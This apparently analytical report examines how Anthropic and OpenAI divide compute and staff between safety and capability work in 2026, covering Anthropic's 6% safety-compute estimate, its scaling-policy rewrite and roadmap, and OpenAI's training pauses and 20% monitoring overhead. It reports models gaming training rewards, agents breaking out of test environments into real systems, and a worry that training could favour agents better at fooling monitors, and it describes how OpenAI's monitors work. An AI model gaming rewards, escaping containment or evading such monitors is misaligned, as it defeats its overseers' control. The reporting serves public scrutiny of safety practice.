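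### Why the counts can't explain a release

In early 2024 OpenAI's Superalignment team would have done respectably on all these measures because it had staff, published papers and a public promise of compute. Lists of its staff and publications would not have shown the requests for chips that, by Kahn's account, executives refused.

Outsiders can learn from a count of safety staff how many people could have raised a concern about releasing a model, but not whether anyone did or whether managers listened. According to Olson, former employees said they had rarely seen a company hold back a model over safety. Managers may have overruled objections, or few models may have given cause for one. To find out which, outsiders would need a record of each time safety staff asked for a delay and what happened next.

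The Future of Life Institute's evidence bears more directly on release decisions because its reviewers examined who has the authority to make them. They found that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI has no procedure linking a breach of its risk thresholds to a deployment decision. These findings concern written rules, though, and a company might follow good rules badly or consult its safety staff without being required to.

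In one survey answer, OpenAI said that outside experts finished their safety tests only after the company had begun using the model widely internally. Their final results therefore came too late to affect the decision to use it internally, although they could still have affected the public launch. To find out whether they did, outsiders would need to know what the tests found and what OpenAI changed in response.

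Even a full public list of delayed launches would leave out some of safety researchers' influence. If they notice a problem early in training and fix it, the model comes out on schedule and outsiders see no sign that they intervened.

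## Anthropic's 2026 figures for compute spent on safety

Anthropic estimated that safety accounted for 6% of its R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July, and published the estimate on 17 September 2026. In October, its Form S-1 gave its total compute spending for the first half of the year. Applying the 6% share to the research part of that spending gives roughly $356 million for safety over the six months, or 4% of total compute spending. This amount is rough because the two documents measure different things over different periods.

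### How Anthropic arrived at 6%

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published days after Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down together. Anthropic proposed that developers report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for including compute, which is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor can check total compute using invoices and records of chips and electricity, but the split between safety and capability is much harder to verify because it depends on what each job was for.

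Anthropic sorted a week of R&D compute into safety work and everything else. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work. These are kinds of research and testing, so the list fits Soni's phrase "safety work" better than Ghaffary's "safety monitoring". It is unclear whether the 6% also includes the monitors that screen Anthropic's own agents. If it does, they could account for a noticeable part of it, since they checked more than a billion decisions in August.

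Anthropic counts compute for dual-use research as capability work when the research helps safety and capability equally. This rule only settles ties, so Anthropic presumably counted a project that helped safety more than capability as safety work, even if it also made the company's models more useful. Other rules could give very different shares. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of R&D compute, with 20 going to work that only helps safety, 40 to work that mostly helps safety, 50 to work that helps both equally, and 890 to work that mostly or only helps capability. The safety share would be 2% if only the first group counted, 6% if the second did too, and 11% if the third did as well.

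| Rule for mixed work (invented example) | Units counted as safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ties count as safety | 110 | 11% |
| Ties count half each way | 85 | 8.5% |
| Ties count as capability, as at Anthropic | 60 | 6% |
| Any benefit to capability makes it capability work | 20 | 2% |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes the strictest rule and calls for developers to publish audited breakdowns of their compute. Anthropic's method is therefore conservative compared with splitting ties, but generous by Dean and Larsen's standard.

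Neither Soni nor Infobae explains who or what applied the labels. A developer could label each job by the team that ran it, but that would count a safety team's product work as safety and miss safety work done elsewhere. It could ask researchers to label their own jobs, but they might count too much of their work as safety if they knew the company would publish the total. Dean and Larsen suggest combining AI classification with human checks, based on a log of each research job's owner, chips, code and data. They also suggest that the developer describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it classed as unrelated to capability, so that readers can judge the labels.

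Anthropic disclosed more about how it measured Claude's part in its research. It used internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today reported that the company acknowledged that the industry lacks standard methods. Without them, another developer could also report 6% but be measuring something quite different.

### What the 12% refers to

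Anthropic's post also gives a figure of 12%, which news outlets have interpreted in two incompatible ways. Soni, Business Today, Mint, Infobae and, in Hebrew, Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* reported that safety received 12% of the compute used for research carried out by AI itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reported that AI-driven research made up 12% of all R&D compute.

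The first meaning is almost certainly right. Five outlets writing in three languages agree on it, while EconoTimes appears to be alone in its version, which it published more than five weeks after the post. Ghaffary's looser wording, that 6 to 12% went to safety depending on the type of research, also makes sense only if both numbers are shares that went to safety.

The two percentages therefore have different denominators, and adding or averaging them would be a mistake. If AI-driven research was part of the R&D total, it used at most half of that compute, because 12% of a larger share would exceed the 6% of the total that went to safety. If it used a fifth, safety's share of the remaining R&D compute would be 4.5%. Whatever the fraction, AI-driven research would make up about twice as large a share of safety compute as of all R&D compute.

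Safety's larger share of AI-driven compute doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's agents prioritize safety more than its managers do. Anthropic cautions, according to Infobae, that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. Large training runs add a great deal to total R&D compute, so if Anthropic does not count them as AI-driven research, safety's share of the AI-driven part will look larger simply because those runs are excluded. The 26% figure for research that Claude "leads" can't be used as the missing fraction, because it is a share of work in August, not of compute in July.

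### From a share to an amount in dollars

The S-1 covers January to June 2026. Tom's Hardware used it to calculate two percentages, but both come from the same subtraction, so they are not competing estimates.

| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars | Share of all compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 8.95 | 100% |
| Serving paying customers | 2.38 | at most 27% |
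| Everything outside paying customers | 6.57 | at least 73% |
| Free access to Claude, estimated | at most 0.64 | at most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least 5.93 | at least 66% |
| Safety, if it received 6% of the line above | 0.356 | 4% |

The 73% still includes inference for people who use Claude without paying. Excluding it leaves the 66%. Tom's Hardware used its highest estimate of the cost of free access, so the true figure for training, research and internal use should, if anything, be higher than $5.93 billion. If free access had cost nothing, 6% of the remainder would be $394 million.

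If Anthropic spent $356 million on compute for safety over 26 weeks, it spent about $14 million a week. The 4% figure is also the better one to compare with OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20%, because both are shares of totals that include compute used for customers, although OpenAI promised a fixed amount.

According to the filing, Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, about half of its compute spending at the time. At 6%, safety would have received $72 million. Spending on training, research and internal use grew fivefold over the next year, so safety compute would have had to grow as much to keep the same share. Anthropic's estimate covers a single week, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

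### How far off the $356 million could be

The week Anthropic sampled fell in the third quarter, after the six months the filing covers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, more than in the entire first half, and may have been dividing its compute quite differently by then.

A single week can also be unrepresentative. If a developer uses 100 units of compute for R&D, including 6 for safety and 30 for a final training run, safety's share is 6%. When the run ends and the developer uses those 30 units to serve customers instead, the share rises to 8.6%, although safety researchers have no more compute than before. A company could also choose a week when safety's share was high. There is no sign that Anthropic did, and publishing the figure regularly would make this harder.

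The categories may not match either. The $5.93 billion is what remains after Tom's Hardware subtracts spending on customers and free users, so it includes any use of Claude by staff outside research, such as lawyers or accountants. If that use came to $1 billion, a deliberately high guess, safety's 6% of the remainder would be $296 million.

According to the filing, Anthropic records the expense of compute as it becomes available, so the spending figure can include chips not yet in use. Dean and Larsen list idle compute as a separate category, at 7%, in a made-up example of a developer's disclosure. If 7% of Anthropic's spending had gone on idle chips and the research figure included all of that money, the estimate for safety would fall to about $318 million.

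The research figure may also leave out some safety compute. Developers run classifiers, small models that check customers' requests for misuse, and could reasonably count that compute as part of serving customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, these classifiers use 4% of all compute, the same share as research unrelated to capability, so including them would double the safety share.

Safety's share of computing power can also differ from its share of spending, because Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, which don't all cost the same for the same amount of work. If safety researchers mostly used chips that cost half as much per unit of computing power as the others, 6% of the computing power would be about 3% of the cost. For this reason, Dean and Larsen want developers to convert all their chips into a common unit and publish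 the conversion rates.

Most of these corrections would change the estimate by tens of millions of dollars, but the rule for counting mixed work could change it by much more. With the invented mix of projects above, the most generous rule would raise the estimate from $356 million to about $650 million, and the strictest would lower it to about $120 million, for the same research.

The spending totals in Anthropic's S-1 also deserve more trust than the 6% figure. Anthropic can be sued under US securities law for false statements in the S-1, so it has a strong reason to get the totals right. The 6% is its own estimate, published before the outside evaluators it plans to bring into the company could check it.

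### What the prospectus discloses about the split

Anthropic doesn't disclose in the filing how it divides its compute, but it does describe some of the pressures on that decision. According to Tom's Hardware, the company wrote that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". The amount of compute it had also did not rise and fall with demand during the period.

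Turning customers away can mean losing a lot of revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers. At that rate, $356 million of extra serving capacity would have brought in around $2.4 billion. This overstates what Anthropic gave up, because the next customers would probably have been worth less than the average one and some research chips may be poorly suited to serving them. But the potential revenue helps explain why a manager might see safety compute as expensive.

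Anthropic had the cash to spend more on safety compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, hundreds of times the estimate for safety compute. In his reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If he is right, Anthropic has given investors a strong reason to expect it to use spare research chips for capability work.

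Mowshowitz argues that the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That would be unsurprising in a document written to sell shares, since investors may see safety spending as money lost. The September post was meant to persuade the public that developers can report their own progress honestly. Anthropic had a reason to look careful in the post and commercial in the filing, so neither is a neutral account of how it sets priorities.

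The 6% figure also covers only one week and does not commit Anthropic to that share in future weeks. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed, as examples of what measuring compute would make possible, reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. None of the reports on the post describes a rule that raises the safety share before a launch. Anthropic sets its conditions for training and releasing models in a separate safety policy.

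### Later figures

Anthropic said it would publish its measures regularly, but on 25 October EconoTimes was still reporting the figures from the July week. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measures like these, giving them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

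Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications, has more recent information on total spending. It reports that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, more slowly than Anthropic's, but gives no safety share for either company. If the 66% and the 6% had both still held at Anthropic in the third quarter, safety would have received about $400 million in those three months, more than in the whole first half.

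Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm either percentage for the third quarter yet. The first version of the S-1 left out third-quarter results, which Mowshowitz expects the company to add when it prices its shares. An amended filing could update the 66%, but the 6% will stay a July figure until Anthropic repeats the measurement.

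## Anthropic's scaling policy and safety roadmap

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In the policy, it promised not to train or release a dangerous model until the safeguards were ready, which was the closest it came to a binding promise on safety work. It expected the threat of a delay to get the safeguards built. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, made most of that promise depend on what its competitors do, and began publishing safety goals with dates.

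### How a pause pledge was meant to pay for safeguards

Anthropic's original policy required the company to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon. In its account of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined the second and third levels in detail and left the later ones mostly blank until it knew more about the models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

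A pledge not to launch a model until its required safeguards are ready can increase safety funding without anyone setting a safety budget. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $5 million a day, and finds that the safeguards will be ready 30 days after the planned launch. Waiting would postpone $150 million in sales. If $20 million of extra staff and compute would get the safeguards done on time, the managers who want the launch will ask for the money themselves. Without the pledge, the launch wouldn't depend on the safeguards, and the safety team would have to request the money itself.

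Anthropic says that to meet the third level of its scaling policy, it built classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It says it activated the third-level safeguards in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. It gave no figure, and outsiders can't tell how much of the work it would have funded anyway, since a company that sells a chatbot to the public has other reasons to keep weapons advice out of it.

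Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the classifiers had not covered some of its contractors' use of the models for eleven months after May 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A launch deadline gives managers a reason to get a safeguard built, but much less reason to pay someone to keep checking that it covers every use of the model.

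### What changed before version 3.0

Anthropic had already loosened parts of the policy. Its early testing method specified 1% of compute for elicitation, drawing out the most a model can do so that a weak test doesn't make a dangerous model look harmless. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the effort a real attacker would make, because it had found that specific methods go out of date. It also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests.

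In May 2025, the month it activated the third-level safeguards, Anthropic narrowed their security standard. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, or any insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it added little to the risk, because its main worry was large numbers of people bypassing the safeguards. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is making such a change for sound reasons or to make its own test easier to pass.

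After these revisions, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as Anthropic's public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

### The clause that replaced the pledge

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It will then delay development and release as long as it lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good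 as theirs. Only a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one counted as highly capable.

Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic was most worried about this situation when it rewrote the policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The second concern is about funding, because a company that stops releasing models eventually earns less and then has fewer chips, including for its safety teams.

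Anthropic kept one unconditional promise, to maintain or improve its third-level protections whatever other companies do. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The July version says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, but that isn't firm enough for a manager to budget around.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Besides competition, Anthropic attributed the change to its capability thresholds, which had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic treated this as a reason to stop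 relying on fixed thresholds. It could also be a reason to release models more slowly or to fund faster studies, since Anthropic's own new models helped make the results out of date.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, a US research organisation, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned towards competitiveness. Anthropic said it could have defined the fourth and fifth levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

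This is a reasonable objection to the old launch condition. If a company can't meet a condition for launch, more money for safeguards won't end the delay, and the company will probably rewrite the condition. The argument from competition is weaker, because every leading developer can make it about the others. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

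In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that the new version contained "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. He had some sympathy with a company that does not know all its red lines in advance, but thought it a bad sign that Anthropic could not state any. He also objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

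Anthropic has partly answered the last point by letting outsiders comment. The policy requires an external review when a Risk Report, its regular account of the dangers its models pose, covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic did not think its models in February required a review, but it invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to assess part of the first report. METR (2026) reviewed the section on models that automate AI research, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, has been able to request such reviews, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers only give opinions, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a model goes ahead.

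### Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must also publish an analysis of that model's risks. For models it uses only internally, it must do so within 30 days of deciding that a model poses significantly greater risks. In each report, it explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks and lists any roadmap goals it changed or missed.

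The second full report, published on 14 August 2026, was 186 pages long. In it Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reported. Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It had no plans to release that model. Under the policy, a higher risk rating doesn't trigger extra spending or an automatic delay, so the change did not necessarily affect anyone's budget.

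### The roadmap's goals and what became of them

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is the part of the new policy most relevant to resources. Anthropic wrote that it wanted a way to push work that is "challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource" because it needs several departments and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. The company publishes the roadmap's goals in redacted form, shows the full version to all full-time employees, and reports on whether it met the goals. It describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include making sure the policy has enough resources, but Anthropic does not specify an amount of money, staff or compute for any goal.

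The table combines the roadmap as it stood in late November 2026 with the archive in Anthropic's *Previous goals*.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
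| Plan a research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check systematically that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
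| Find flaws in safeguards better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks that use Claude | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; Anthropic added to it in October |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open, added in October |
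| Propose policies on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Open, added in October |

Anthropic has a fairly good record on the goals that have come due, though it judges its own results. For its safeguards goal, which it reported meeting, it compared an automated system with the human participants in its bounty programme on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system matched the best human entry in one of the 24 combinations and beat it in the other 23. It took no more than 48 hours each time, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. In February, Anthropic had described the goal as a research problem on which progress might be hard to predict, and had only moderate confidence that it would succeed.

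The security projects show more clearly how the roadmap affects resources. On 5 May, ten days before the first phase of the research environment was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to free staff for the wider list of security improvements. It judged that this would do more for safety, and its reasoning is plausible, because early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. When it reported on the project in October, it said it had left out the matching physical security controls "in favor of other work". Anthropic only had to add a paragraph to a public list of updates to postpone the goal, and no launch depended on meeting it.

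The roadmap's only dated goal on alignment concerned Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. Anthropic met much of the goal by keeping the public text up to date, testing its models against it, and making interpretability a regular part of those tests. But it tested its own safety arguments less thoroughly than intended, and it stopped routinely running a new check on its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. On 19 October, eighteen days after the target date, it retired the goal while it considered which goals work best for alignment. Until it sets another, its only dated promise on alignment is to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

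Anthropic's roadmap currently has dates for security, preventing misuse and policy proposals, but none for new research on whether models pursue the right aims.

### The pauses and staff moves of 2026

Anthropic made its largest known shift of staff in 2026 before the incidents that later made headlines. In early April its security team led a company-wide effort to harden its defences, because it thought the Claude Mythos models were capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had returned by early summer.

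Anthropic's dates show that the engineers' move was not part of the response to the incidents disclosed in July, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it that way. The number of engineers moved is large compared with the 119 full-time safety staff that Glass.ai counted at Anthropic, a count the company disputes. But it is not a measure of safety research, because reliability includes keeping the service running for customers, and Anthropic says the reliability push took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary.

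Anthropic also slowed its training before July. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks in artificial environments, and a badly built environment can teach the model to cheat. In February Anthropic discarded three days of a Mythos training run after the model began to game its rewards. By spring it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and allowed them back only after repairs. Safety work had clearly fallen behind capability work, and Anthropic delayed the capability work until the checks caught up.

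On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests run by an outside partner, which had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It began searching for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then the earliest of the three had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a critical letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

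After the July discovery, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built classifiers that alert a person and block a model's attempts to escape, moved high-risk tests to better isolated systems, and asked outside testers to verify before each test that the environment was sealed. By 31 August, the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review.

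Anthropic was therefore able to move people and delay training without waiting for an incident when its own staff saw the danger coming. The spring effort addressed the threats they had in mind, which were theft of its models and cheating in training. Monitoring of outside tests got this kind of attention only after the failure, and a competitor's disclosure prompted the search. The fixes seem to have taken weeks of engineering and probably cost little compared with a final training run, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the delay. Someone would have had to ask for them, and the roadmap did little to prompt that because its monitoring goal covers Anthropic's internal development and is not due until January 2027.

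### Outside evaluators

The incidents led Anthropic to give outsiders more access. METR agreed to investigate all four, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

Amodei (2026) reported in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the outside evaluators Anthropic promised in September to bring into the company had begun work. He added that Anthropic had taken other early steps towards voluntarily following the principles he proposes for legislation, and hoped to formalise them over time. The embedded evaluators could check the 6% estimate for safety compute and see whether managers refused a safety team's request for chips. How they will be funded is still unsettled, and Anthropic's roadmap goal for 15 December is a proposal on how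 to pay for such evaluators and protect their independence.

### Whether dated goals still tie research to release

Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its models could fully automate the work of large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed it up. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but its long list of security improvements is not due until July 2027. If a model reached that point in February with the list half finished, the old policy would have required Anthropic to put safeguards in place before continuing, although it had never fully defined those safeguards for its most capable models. The current policy would require it to publish an analysis, possibly with an outside review, and would then let it continue unless it was clearly ahead or all its rivals were safer.

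Some safety work still keeps pace with releases by habit. Anthropic audits the alignment of its new models and publishes the results, which takes staff and compute for each major model. Its retired goal included a public commitment to run these audits before releasing any model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. But the officer in charge could allow temporary use inside the company before an audit was finished, and the goal's text said the officer usually would. Anthropic also acknowledged that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

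Unlike a gate, the roadmap can also support work that no launch needs. The research environment and the tool for checking a model's outputs are both meant to defend against attackers that Anthropic may not face for years. The tool has already caught one harmless fault in Anthropic's systems. A dated goal might have protected alignment research in the same way, but Anthropic let its only such goal lapse.

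Anthropic now ties safety work to model development most firmly in its training process, where staff must certify a repaired environment before any new run can use it. If nobody funds the reviewers, the training team cannot use the environment. The published goals have no comparable rule. Anthropic could add one by naming, for each goal, a model it will not release until that goal is met. This would not require restoring a general pledge to pause.

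## OpenAI's 2026 training pauses and the cost of monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

By October OpenAI had twice paused training of its most advanced models, delayed a release and begun using a good deal of compute to monitor its models. It set no target share for safety, unlike in 2023, when it promised 20%. The extra resources resulted from decisions about which work could safely continue.

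### The August pause

The fullest account of the response is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Meanwhile, its staff attacked their own research environments to find weaknesses and extended monitoring.

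OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two weeks were up because it first wanted to see how its models behaved in smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August with new security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

OpenAI had a separate reason to slow work on Astra, the model it released in September as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its frontier safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously slowed one of its models over cyber risks.

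Many Astra workloads then stayed paused until engineers could move them to environments that met the strictest security standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. This probably helped safety researchers a good deal, since they could study Astra while some of their colleagues waited. But the advantage would end once the remaining workloads had been moved, and OpenAI did not specify a number of chips for safety work as part of this priority.

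Meeting the new standards took substantial engineering work and, in OpenAI's words, "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The company didn't say how much it spent or how the chips intended for the paused runs were used in the meantime, if at all. They may have gone to smaller runs, security tests or customers, or stood idle, and OpenAI would have been paying for most of them in any case.

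Some observers doubted that the pause was much of a sacrifice. Joshua Saxe, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, called OpenAI a "rational microeconomic actor", since no company wants to keep training models that hack their way out of their containers and expose it to legal liability. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI more credit than that, but thought the whole industry had invested so little in alignment, oversight and infrastructure that its business was now suffering. If they are right, OpenAI has a reason to keep spending on safety while incidents are expensive, and may spend less after a year with few incidents.

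### What the 20% is a share of

Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly frontier RL runs and internal use of frontier models. It did not monitor every run in which a model had tools. The new system begins with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning, its actions and everything that led up to them.

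OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring therefore also takes up staff time, because people have to be on call.

OpenAI put the extra compute needed for monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". This figure covers only the work that OpenAI monitors, which in August meant RL training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. Some readers took the figure for something larger. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, described it as 20% of OpenAI's research inference, and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon joked "superalignment achieved",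 alluding to the 2023 promise.

OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute went to monitored inference, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out. At a 20% overhead, the monitors would need 2 of every 100 units of a developer's compute if monitored inference took 10 units, and 10 if it took 50.

Monitoring also adds less than 20% to the compute used for a whole training run. In an RL run, the model first attempts tasks, which is inference, and the developer then uses more compute to adjust the model based on the results. If the attempts took 60 units of a 100-unit run, monitoring them at 20% would add 12 units. OpenAI cautioned that the overhead varies substantially between workloads, so the 20% is an average at best.

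### An overhead that grows with use

In August an OpenAI spokesperson said that the 20% reflected the company's internal research and that it would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web. Within weeks OpenAI released Astra and extended the monitoring to all customer use of the model that involved tools. It said this came "with significant compute cost" but gave no percentage. By 18 November it was monitoring its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, as it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

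To compare such an overhead with a fixed research budget, suppose a developer's monitored inference doubles every quarter, monitoring uses 20% as much compute as that inference, and safety researchers have a fixed 40 units of compute per quarter.

| Invented example, in units of compute | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored inference | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
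| Monitoring at 20% | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Safety research | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Monitoring and research together | 60 | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Research as a share of the two | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The developer could truthfully announce that its safety compute had more than tripled within a year, although its researchers had no more compute than at the start. The compute used for monitoring also falls when use falls. If a developer halts a training run, it no longer needs the compute that monitored it, at a time when it may need research most.

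Spending on monitoring funds safeguards rather than new knowledge, since monitoring applies existing methods. A million more checks cover a million more actions without helping researchers learn why a model tries to get around its restrictions or how to train it not to.

The records could still help researchers. OpenAI argued at Astra's release that monitoring gives it a broad view of how its models behave and shows where it could improve their alignment. That is plausible, but researchers have to study the records and run experiments on what they find, and the monitoring overhead doesn't include the cost of that work.

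The monitors also depend on research. They work partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The same 20% could therefore catch less with each new model unless researchers find better methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that if OpenAI shuts down an agent that misbehaves during training and carries on with the others, the training might favour agents that are better at fooling the monitors. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that many details still needed working out and that the team was trying to be careful about such concerns.

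Extra monitoring also uses chips that could serve customers. At an overhead of 20%, every 100 chips running Astra's agents would require another 20 to run the monitors. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to reduce this overhead. It could build better detectors that send fewer false alarms to the compute-intensive investigators, or it could raise the level of suspicion needed to trigger an investigation. Outsiders who saw only that the percentage had fallen could not tell which change OpenAI had made.

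The monitoring overhead might encourage alignment research. OpenAI wants to align future models so well that they never trigger the monitors. The detectors would still run on every token, but the company would save much of the investigators' compute, and those savings could cover the cost of some alignment research.

### Altman's "a lot of compute"

In August Altman told Alex Heath, who writes the newsletter Sources, that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and to the new monitoring systems. His remark, which Mowshowitz reproduced, is the clearest statement that the pause benefited research as well as monitoring. But Altman did not say how much compute was moved or how it was divided, so nearly all of it could have gone to monitoring.

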